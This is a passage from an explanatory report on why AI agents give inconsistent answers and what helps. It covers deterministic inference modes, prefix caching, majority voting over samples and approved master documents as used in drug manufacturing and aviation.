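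The deterministic modes don't always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran the same text through vLLM and SGLang in different batches, in pieces of different sizes, and with and without stored results from earlier requests, then compared the scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. SGLang's mode also matched every time with one attention program, but with another the scores almost always differed between generating text token by token and processing the same text in one go. With Gemma 3 4B, both modes had mismatches in every type of test. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so an operator should check that list before relying on the mode. Not every mismatch changes the text, because the highest-scoring token is usually well ahead of the others.

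Qin and colleagues also built their own server program, with a machine-checked proof that its scores depend only on the request. It passed all 5,488 comparisons. It ran faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than either program's ordinary mode. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", which seems right for someone who controls the server.

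### Stored results and compressed models

Prefix caching is another source of variation for agents, though it hardly affects single questions. At each step, an agent sends the model its whole transcript so far, nearly all of which is unchanged from the previous step. To save time, servers store the intermediate results for the part they have already processed and reuse them. This reuse can change the order in which numbers are added, just as a different batch can.

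Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect on 80 simulated tasks in which an agent used tools over several exchanges with a user. The temperature was zero, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time, which ruled out batch size effects. With prefix caching off, a second run of the tasks matched the first token for token in all ten combinations of model, number format and server program.

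Patodiya ran the model Qwen2.5-7B with and without caching, over ten different orders of the tasks. The cached and uncached runs diverged in 37.4% of tasks when the server stored each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) in 16 bits, and in 82.5% when it stored each weight in about four bits. This compression is called quantization, and people who run models on their own machines commonly use it to save memory. When Patodiya expanded the compressed weights back into a 16-bit file, the model diverged about as often as the original 16-bit model. The extra divergence therefore seems to come mainly from the arithmetic that servers use for compressed weights, and much less from rounding the weights.

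Two cached runs could also give different results. llama.cpp, the server program in most of the tests, keeps a second cache of whole conversations by default. When Patodiya repeated the run, 31 of 80 tasks changed with that cache on, compared with one with it off. When Patodiya put the caches back into the same state before each pass, the results repeated exactly. So the server's output was predictable given its history, but a user's request doesn't contain that history. An agent could send the same transcript twice and get different replies because of the server's earlier work for someone else.

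In these figures, a task counts as changed if a single token differs, so many of the changes may have been as minor as a reworded email. In a separate test on school mathematics, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in the total number of correct answers.

### Small models in finance

Khatchadourian and Franco's study is the main evidence for exact repetition in business tasks. They gave five models three jobs: answering questions from banks' annual filings, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran every combination of model, job and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs.

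At a temperature of zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical output every time. On the questions about filings, consistency was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B and 56% for Mistral Medium. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, reached 12.5%, or two runs in 16. Consistency also varied by task. At a temperature of 0.2, the database queries stayed the same, while consistency on the filings questions was between 25% and 75%.

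Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models are suitable for all regulated tasks, and they class the 120-billion-parameter model as non-compliant. The second conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one model of that size and it differs from the small ones in other ways too. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model nearly twice as large after changing the server's operations, and vLLM lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models it has tested in batch-invariant mode. A bank that wanted to use the 120-billion-parameter model could probably make its outputs repeatable by changing the server.

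The perfect scores are also uncertain, because a result of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of identical runs as low as 81% by the study's statistical method.

### What commercial providers offer

All these fixes require control of the server. A business that rents a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can change only the settings that company offers, and the newest models seem to have fewer of them.

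In 2023, OpenAI offered a seed setting to make outputs repeatable on a "best effort" basis. Each response also carried a fingerprint, a code that identified the model version and server configuration. OpenAI said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. It expected to change the configuration a few times a year. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match.

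OpenAI may be phasing out that seed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users report that it is marked as deprecated in the Chat Completions interface and missing from the Responses interface. OpenAI's reference page for Chat Completions, *Create chat completion*, recommends Responses for new projects and warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. According to OpenAI's list of changes for November 2026, the GPT-6.2 models can call tools only through Responses. If the forum users are right, a developer who builds a tool-calling agent on those models can't set a seed.

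Some of Anthropic's models no longer let developers set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the same settings. If The Star was right that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 by August, Andon Labs probably couldn't have set the model's temperature to zero.

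Rented models also change and disappear. OpenAI sells some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so that developers can stay on one version. But it also set a shutdown date of August 10, 2026 for two of its chat models, and a business using either one for a long task had to switch. Switching can also change the input the model receives. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how its Responses API handles standing instructions and how it preserves the model's earlier reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also lists changes that can break existing programs.

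A bank that has to reproduce a decision years later can't rely on a model hosted by a vendor. It would need to run an open model on its own servers and keep the weights and software. It would also need to keep the same type of GPU, because batch-invariant operations can still give different results on different hardware.

### Seeds and reference images

Many image generators start from random noise, which a seed determines, and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. Users commonly assume that the same description and seed will therefore give the same picture. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models by generating each picture alone and then as part of a batch, with everything else unchanged. Two of the models, Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro, build a picture token by token, as a language model writes text, and need no seed if they always choose the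 most likely token.

The researchers scored each pair of pictures for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. These are the averages for sets of 100 descriptions:

| Image model | Number format | Similarity of the two pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | 16-bit | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 16-bit | 0.999 |
| SDXL | 16-bit | 0.876 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 16-bit | 0.875 |
| HiDream-O1 | 8-bit floating point | 0.686 |
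| Emu3.5 | 16-bit | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B (likeliest token) | 16-bit | 0.418–0.435 |

Repeating a run with the same batch and GPU reproduced every model's pictures exactly. Moving Janus-Pro to another type of GPU changed every picture, by about as much as batching did. The choice of model and number format mattered most. HiDream-O1 was perfectly repeatable in one format but produced visibly different pictures in another.

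The second picture was usually different but equally good, although one scoreboard had the right digits when the model drew it alone and corrupted ones when it drew it in a batch. A logo has to stay the same, so even an equally good alternative is a failure. But the effect might be smaller on a simple moon, because many of the test descriptions were of fine stripes, grids and brickwork, where small numerical changes are easiest to see.

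Using the same seed also doesn't keep a character or a logo the same when the description changes. If Luna had asked for "the moon on a mug" and later for "the moon on a tote bag", the same noise would have led to two different pictures, and possibly to two different faces. A reference image works better. The user supplies an existing picture along with the description to guide the generator. But the generator still draws a new picture, so the result may resemble the reference without matching it. Conde and colleagues describe a related risk in image editing, though they did not measure it. A request to change one object may also alter parts of the image that the user wanted to keep, depending on the batch and the hardware.

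### When the input never repeats

The main objection to this work is that exact repetition requires identical input, and an agent in a long task almost never gets the same input twice. The formal definition in *Vosti* requires the same scores only for the same prompt, and even a different date at the top makes it a different prompt. An agent whose computation repeats exactly could therefore still quote one customer 30 days on Monday and another 14 days on Thursday.

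The objection also weakens the argument from banking. Two applicants with the same finances but different names are different inputs, and exact repetition doesn't make the model treat them alike. Models' uneven results on the near-identical questions in Humanity's First Exam suggest this matters. Exact repetition lets a bank reproduce its decision on one applicant, which is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that similar applicants get similar decisions.

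Defenders reply that exact repetition is still worth having because it lets engineers reproduce failures. Suppose an agent gives a wrong return period in one run out of ten, and an engineer rewords the instructions to fix it. Even if the new wording makes no difference, ten test runs in a row will all come out right 35% of the time. The engineer would need 29 correct runs in a row to bring the chance of wrongly accepting a useless fix below 5%. With exact repetition, the engineer can load the context in which the mistake happened, reproduce it, change the instructions and see at once whether the reply changes. A recording of the old run would show what went wrong, but the engineer has to run the model again to see how it responds to the new instructions.

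This is an advantage, but a single repeatable run can still mislead. Rewording the instructions changes every score a little, so the mistake may disappear only because two nearly tied scores switched order. The engineer still has to try the fix on other customers' emails, or with several seeds. Exact repetition makes each test dependable but doesn't reduce the number of different cases to test.

Defenders also reply that removing numerical noise isolates the remaining causes of variation. If the Princeton tests at temperature zero had run on a repeatable server, only the live web pages and the simulated customer could have caused any variation. An engineer could use the same method on a business agent to find out whether two runs differed because of the model or because a supplier's website had changed.

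For either purpose, the deterministic mode has to be on when the failure happens. If an engineer turns it on afterwards, the model runs different operations from those that produced the mistake, so it may pick the other of two nearly tied tokens and the mistake may not recur. A mode that multiplies response times is hard to justify for everyday work, which may be why developers of these modes recommend them mostly for debugging and for training models. Detent adds 4% to 17% to the time per token, so a business that runs its own model could leave exact repetition on permanently.

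## The case for taking several samples and keeping the common answer

Some engineers want to use a model's randomness instead of removing it. They argue that there are usually several ways to reason towards a right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong ones, so the answer that recurs across samples is likely to be right. If an agent drafts five answers to a question and keeps the most common one, the result should be right more often than a single draft. It should also vary less, since one odd draft can't change the outcome on its own. The method needs no control of the server, so a business can use it with rented models that no longer accept a seed or a temperature.

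### Forty solutions to one problem

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. Then they sampled 40 separate solutions to the same problem, ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers. If 22 solutions ended in "18", ten in "26" and the rest in other numbers, they took 18 as the answer. The method needs no extra training or answer key.

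Google's PaLM-540B, the largest of four models tested, solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems at a temperature of zero and 74.4% when the most common answer from several samples was used. All four models improved, though the smallest rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Taking several samples helps because of the vote. One random sample is usually less accurate than the answer at temperature zero. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023), which compared the three methods on the same kind of problem, the model PaLM 2-L solved 85.7% at temperature zero, 82.9% with one random sample and 90.4% with a majority vote over eight samples. *Rating Roulette* (2025) similarly found that when models grade texts, a majority of three ratings was more accurate than a single rating, and turning sampling off lowered accuracy. These results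 are evidence against making temperature zero the default, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the answer that most chains of reasoning reach.

### Five votes on a refund

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a broken mug qualifies for a refund, and suppose that each sample has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if three, four or five of the samples are right, which has a probability of

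10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

Two single samples agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The most common answer from five samples is right 84% of the time, so two answers chosen this way agree 73% of the time.

| Each sample right | Majority of five right | Two single samples agree | Two panels of five agree |
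|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 58% | 73% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% | 57% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |

The last two rows have the same agreement but very different accuracy. Voting makes the agent more likely to return the answer the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, the agent becomes more consistent but less accurate.

Larger panels strengthen both effects. With 21 votes, the agent that is right on 70% of single samples would be right 97% of the time, and two panels would agree 95% of the time. An even number of votes is wasteful. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that a fourth vote on a yes/no question adds nothing to the first three if a coin toss settles ties.

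### Mistakes that every sample repeats

The table assumes that every case is equally hard. An agent with the same 70% average might instead always handle 70% of customers' emails correctly and always get the other 30% wrong. Taking a vote among five samples would leave it at 70%, because all five would make the same mistake. Adobe's documentation assistant was fairly close to this, so a vote could have affected fewer than a fifth of its questions.

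Liu describes a test of whether voting will help with yes/no decisions. The developer collects past cases with known answers and runs the model twice on each. If exactly one run is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, a majority vote of three runs is certain to improve accuracy, apart from sampling error in the test. Suppose both runs are right on 800 of 1,000 emails, one is right on 150 and neither is right on 50. A single run is then right 87.5% of the time, and by Liu's formulas a majority of three would be right between 89.0% and 93.7% of the time.

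Voting gains almost nothing if repeated runs almost never disagree. In one of Liu's settings, two runs of Qwen2.5-7B received different scores on only about 0.6% of cases, which ruled out a gain of even half a point from three or five votes. Raising the temperature creates more disagreement for voting to resolve. When Liu raised it from 0.2 to 2 for a Llama model, the gain from five votes rose from slightly below zero to 2.6 points, although single answers became less accurate.

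Voting does the most harm on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on graduate-level science problems with up to 64 samples. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for another, because each model's most common answer to those problems was wrong.

### Gains and costs with reasoning models

Voting corrects fewer errors in newer models because they make fewer than the models of 2022, whose errors were frequent and scattered. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that require facts from several documents. Taking 20 samples raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question in 250, and used about 20 times as many tokens. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times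 as many tokens.

Loo considers both gains too small for the price. The second result cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, and whether that is worth the price depends on how serious a mistake would be. A business might pay 15 times as much for a decision to dismiss an employee, but it wouldn't for every email.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated the effect of reasoning from other differences between models by testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen3 model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Matching wrong answers can outnumber the right answer and win the vote.

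But reasoning also left fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. On the mathematics set, eight samples added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, which removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by measures of the model's confidence, but none of 280 combinations reliably beat a plain count.

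Voting has even less room to improve the best current models on easy questions. A vote can't choose an answer that no sample gave, so on Humanity's First Exam four votes could have added at most 0.1 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's average and at most 15 points to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's.

### Panels of different models

Different models make some of the same mistakes, so asking several models instead of one may not correct a repeated error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this overlap is greater among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

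*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The variance shrinks towards zero as uncorrelated voters are added, but if the voters have an average correlation of ρ, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. N correlated voters therefore reduce the variance only as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones would. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models from nine developers on a mix of tests. By this formula, they reduce the variance about as much as two independent voters would.

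Weak models can also outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one.

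Choosing a diverse panel of models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels chosen for diversity with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, by up to 4.3 per 100 questions.

### Voting on free text

A program can find the most common answer when the answers are short, such as "30 days" or "14 days", but five drafts of an email to a customer will rarely match word for word. Chen and colleagues' method, universal self-consistency, puts all the drafts into one prompt and asks the model to pick the one most consistent with the others. A judge model rated 67.7% of PaLM 2-L's answers truthful when the method used eight drafts, compared with 62.1% at temperature zero.

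A model chooses among the drafts, and it can choose wrongly. With 16 drafts, accuracy on school mathematics fell, perhaps because the model miscounted the answers. Agreement also isn't always the best criterion. For summaries of government reports, asking for the most detailed draft worked better than asking for the most consistent one.

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes turning each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looking for where the drafts cluster. This avoids the long prompt, but it might well put contradictory drafts in the same cluster if their wording is nearly identical, as it was in the Adobe assistant's two answers about resetting a sandbox.

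### A million moves without an error

In a long task, an agent can vote at each step instead of once at the end, which stops an early mistake from spoiling the later work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

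The researchers, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program kept sampling until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed that answer to the next call. It discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made all the moves without an error.

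If each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples give the same answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, taking a single sample per move would lead to about 1,000 errors over the puzzle's million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. If the model gets one move in 100 wrong, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance of a perfect solution, but a four-vote lead gives 99%. The required lead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of moves.

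Keeping the most common answer works only if the right answer is the likeliest one at every step. It also assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. However, the first two samples were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The steps must also be small, with answers that a program can compare. At 90% accuracy per step, two samples of a ten-step sequence would both be entirely right only 12% of the time, so a vote on whole sequences would rarely have matching answers to count. A short program can solve this puzzle without a language model. The researchers chose the puzzle and supplied the strategy to test whether a model can carry out a known plan for a very long time. Some of a shop's work meets these conditions, such as checking each order against a price list. Commissioning a mural doesn't, because nobody can list the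 steps in advance and two good emails to a muralist won't match.

### Steps that don't line up

Results are mixed for agents that do more ordinary work. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had an agent choose every click and keystroke in a web browser by a vote among several samples. On one set of tasks, ten samples per step raised success from 38.8% to 43.2% but used almost ten times the tokens. On another set, with longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20. The researchers think the samples worded the same action differently, which split the vote. They got better results by having the model choose among the candidates, and better still by doing this only when the votes were divided.

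Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the test closest to a long business task. Four agents played a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which each firm decides every week how much to order from the next. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, the orders differed, and the differences grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory. The researchers then took the most common order from 10 samples, and later from 100. Orders still varied substantially in both cases, and using the median instead gave similar results.

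One explanation in the paper is that the model has no sound ordering policy, so more samples repeat the same poor reasoning. That would explain bad orders but not why they differ between runs, since a consistently bad policy would give the same orders every time. The paper's other explanation fits better: voting leaves some variation in each order, which changes the stock and the backlog, so the following week's vote starts from a different position. The agents used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might settle on steadier orders. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that voting at each step will keep a six-week task consistent across runs.

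### Disagreement as a reason to stop

A split vote is useful even when the majority answer is unreliable, because it identifies a case that may need attention. At 70% accuracy per sample, three independent samples all agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. An agent could act on those cases and pass the rest to a person. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that agents gained far more from answering only when three runs agreed than from taking the majority answer.

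The person who settles a case can also use it to prevent similar disagreements. In the abstract for the QCon San Francisco talk *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), Dianhuan Lin of the software company Datadog observes that changed answers cluster where evidence is incomplete or a policy is ambiguous. Lin suggests using each changed answer to decide what to improve, such as by clarifying the policy or adding a precedent. If an agent offers a refund for a broken mug in eight samples and store credit in two, the instruction "offer something fair" is probably too vague. The owner can replace it with a rule, and later emails about broken mugs should not need a vote.

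Agreement between samples is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined hard science questions on which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and found that 48% of the agreed answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now old, but Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often, which suggests that the problem hasn't gone away.

Samples also agree when they all lack the same information. Luna apparently didn't have its earlier warnings in context when it first recommended what to do about the late employee. Five samples from that context might all have recommended another warning, and the unanimous vote would not have revealed the problem.

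### Refunds, replies and moons

Voting suits decisions best, because a decision often has a short list of options and a program can count how often each one is chosen. The cost of the extra samples is also easier to justify for a dismissal or a large order than for routine work.

For messages, voting on the facts makes more sense than voting on the wording. An agent could look up the return period five times, keep the most common answer and write one email that includes it. A separate check would still have to confirm that the email states the chosen period.

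Voting doesn't work for logos. If the logo is a moon with a face, averaging two drawings of it gives a blur. A program could pick the most typical of ten drawings, but next month it would choose from ten new ones, and the most typical of those would have a slightly different face.

Decisions have the same problem over time. Even with identical input, two five-sample votes disagree 27% of the time when each sample is 70% accurate, and in a long task the input also changes. Suppose that on Monday each sample has a 70% chance of answering "30 days" and a 30% chance of answering "14 days", but on Thursday the question is worded differently and the chance of "30 days" falls to 40%. Two single samples, one from each day, would contradict each other 54% of the time. Two five-sample votes would do so 62% of the time, because voting makes each day's more likely answer even more likely to be chosen.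 The agent can avoid this by storing Monday's result and reusing it on Thursday, which also means running only one vote.

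## The case for approved master documents, as regulated industries use them

An agent that stores Monday's answer and reuses it on Thursday would be following a practice that drug makers and aircraft factories have long used with their workers. One person writes an instruction, such as how much of an ingredient to add, and another approves it. Everyone then works from the approved version, called the master copy, so a company with thousands of workers doesn't depend on each one's memory. Document control is the set of rules for approving, numbering, distributing, changing and withdrawing these documents.

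The argument for giving agents approved master documents is that they cover cases the other remedies miss. Making a model repeat its output exactly helps only when the input is identical, and voting among several samples can make answers from different days conflict more often than single samples would. If a shop's master document sets a 30-day return period, that period stays the same regardless of how the customer words the question, which model the shop uses that month, or how many sub-agents are answering email. If the owner changes the period to 45 days, one edit updates every later reply. The model can still choose its words at random as long as it copies the number from the document.

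The hard part of using a master document is getting it copied accurately. Air Canada had a correct policy on its website, but its chatbot contradicted the policy while linking to it. Regulated companies have similar trouble with people, so many of their rules cover how an approved document reaches the person doing the work and how to check afterwards that the person used it.

### A cough syrup recipe, from draft to withdrawal

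US drug rules require a company that makes cough syrup, for example, to have a master production record, which is in effect the recipe. *Master production and control records*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives the record's purpose as "to assure uniformity from batch to batch".

A chemist drafts the master document, which must list every ingredient by weight or measure, give complete manufacturing instructions, and state the expected yield, with limits beyond which the company must investigate. It must also include a specimen or copy of every label, signed and dated by whoever approved that label. The amount of an ingredient may vary within reason if the master contains a justification, so batches can differ as long as someone has decided in advance how much variation is acceptable.

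Approval takes two people. One prepares the master, dates it and signs it by hand, and the other independently checks and signs it. ISO 9001, a quality management standard for companies in any industry, is looser. Clause 7.5 of its 2015 edition requires review and approval but lets the company decide who does them. Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485, the equivalent standard for medical devices, requires someone to review and approve each document before the company issues it.

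The approved recipe then needs an identifier, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same one. Clause 7.5 suggests a title, date, author or reference number, and requires control of changes, for example through version numbers. The syrup's master might be MR-014, version 1.

Next, the recipe has to reach the factory floor. ISO 9001 requires documents to be available where and when people need them. The drug rules are stricter. The eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978) requires the file for each batch to contain an accurate reproduction of the master, and someone must check, date and sign that copy. Workers therefore don't retype the recipe from memory or use an outdated printout.

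Six months later, the supplier stops selling one of the sweeteners. An operator who knows a good substitute can't simply use it. Someone has to request a change, and under ISO 13485 either the people who approved the original or another designated group with access to the relevant background must review the request. If they agree, MR-014 becomes version 2.

The company then has to withdraw version 1. ISO 13485 requires the company to prevent accidental use of obsolete documents and to keep at least one copy of each for a set period. The old copy is useful because bottles made from version 1 may be on sale for years, and someone investigating a complaint would need to know what went into them.

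These rules have changed little in the latest revisions. ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on September 16, 2026, according to DQS's *ISO 9001 Revision 2026*. Certified companies have until September 30, 2029 to move to it, according to ISO 9001 Checklist's *ISO 9001:2026 revision update*. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, written before the new edition came out, says the revision mainly keeps the 2015 framework and requirements. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted ISO 13485 to align its rules with those of other regulators, according to its *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The change took effect on February 2, 2026, according to Greenlight Guru's *21 CFR Part 820*.

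### Documents and records

Document control depends on distinguishing documents, which describe what people should do, from records, which describe what they did. The syrup recipe is a document, and the completed file for batch 212, with the weights an operator measured, is a record.

A company should update a document whenever a better version is available, but it should never update a record, because a record is evidence about the past. If an operator wrote down a wrong weight, clause 4.2.5 of ISO 13485 requires the correction to remain identifiable as a change. In the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, companies "maintain" documents and "retain" records. Some languages don't clearly distinguish these verbs. Omnex's *What's Changing in ISO 9001:2026* (2026) reports that the draft of the new edition replaces them with "be available as documented information" for documents and "available as evidence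 of" for records.

A US batch record must document every significant step, with dates, equipment, ingredient batches, test results and copies of all labels. It also names the people who performed and checked each step. If a machine performed the step, the record names the person who checked the machine's work, which is a useful precedent for agents. The eCFR's *Production record review* requires the company's quality unit to review the whole record before releasing the batch and to investigate any unexplained discrepancy.

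Andon Market's trouble with its late employee involved both a document and a record. The handbook, a document, was no longer in the agent's context, and the log of late arrivals, a record, was incomplete. Applying the handbook's rule required counting late arrivals, so even with the handbook in context, the agent could still have got the count wrong from that log.

### Europe's draft rule for AI in drug factories

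Drug regulators have begun to write rules for AI. The strictest so far is the draft *Annex 22*, which the European Commission wrote with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, as an addition to Europe's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers AI in "critical" applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and it would keep language models out of them.

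For this work, the draft allows only static, deterministic models, which don't learn while in use and, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In less critical work, a company may use them if qualified people are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The definition doesn't quite match the exclusion. A language model running at temperature zero on a batch-invariant server would be static and deterministic, but the draft still excludes it.

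The draft's sections on change control may be more useful to someone running an agent. A company must put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using them. It must document any later change, assess whether the model needs retesting, and justify any decision not to retest. If Andon Labs did switch Luna's model over the summer, a drug factory making the same change would have had to complete these steps first.

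None of this is in force. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* described the text as still a draft on November 4, 2026, and reported that the consultation, which ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, drew about 1,300 comments. The final version may not keep the ban on language models. In February 2026, industry representatives asked for the models to be allowed in critical work under a risk-based framework, according to a European Medicines Agency (EMA) meeting summary (2026). The page for an EMA workshop held that summer, *Good manufacturing practice*, acknowledges support for the idea among those consulted and lists questions for experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned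 publication date.

Human reviewers who approve an AI tool's outputs one at a time can miss errors that are visible only across many outputs. The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example in the Pharmaceutical Online column. A drug company used an AI tool to rate production faults as low, medium or high risk, and its quality team approved each rating. Every rating looked reasonable, but when the company compared several months of ratings by site, it noticed that one site had never received a "high". The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. This site did packaging, so its reports lacked the words that the tool associated with danger.

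A reviewer who looks at one item at a time can't see a pattern like that. Suppose 10% of faults elsewhere are high risk. One fault with a lower rating would be unremarkable, but 30 in a row would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. A shop owner who approves an agent's refunds one by one would miss such patterns too, and would do better to compare a month's refunds now and then.

### A recipe that no one had checked

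Agents can also write the master documents themselves, which got a small drug manufacturer in Michigan into trouble in 2026. The FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab and sent it a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on April 2. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records, according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*. It had apparently used them without further review, and it has since stopped making drugs.

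The FDA objected to the missing review. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes an attorney's view that the letter doesn't mean the agency is against AI. A recipe written by a chemist and checked by nobody else would also have violated the ordinary drug rules.

If document control is fully automated, an agent can draft a return policy, approve it and store it as the master. Its answers will then be consistent, but if the draft was wrong, every customer gets the same wrong answer. Having a second agent approve the draft is better than nothing, but models share many of their mistakes, so this is a weaker check than the independent second person the drug rule requires.

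### The door plug

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a detailed account of how document control works in practice on a factory floor. On January 5, 2024, a door plug came off a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed past 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel about the size of a door that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards had been missing since the airplane left the factory.

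Boeing had a written procedure that should have prevented this. Anyone who disturbed a part that had passed inspection had to create a removal record first. That record would have listed the steps for putting the part back and required an inspector to check the result.

In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington needed to replace damaged rivets next to the door plug. On September 17, someone wrote in the factory's tracking log, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." Someone opened the plug the next morning without writing the removal record. The only worker with long experience of these plugs was on leave, and none of the door staff on duty had ever opened one. On the evening of September 19, after the door team's shift, somebody closed the plug without its bolts. NTSB investigators never established who opened or closed it.

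On September 20, a quality inspector gave the final approval for covering the area with insulation. Her job at that step was to verify that people had signed for all the rivet work, which they had, and it didn't involve looking at the airplane. Because there was no removal record, the paperwork didn't show that anyone had touched the plug.

Earlier that month, a contract mechanic and an inspector had signed a record for the same repair saying that the damaged rivets had been replaced. Boeing's own inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The mechanic's employer said he had confused the airplane with another one he was working on that day.

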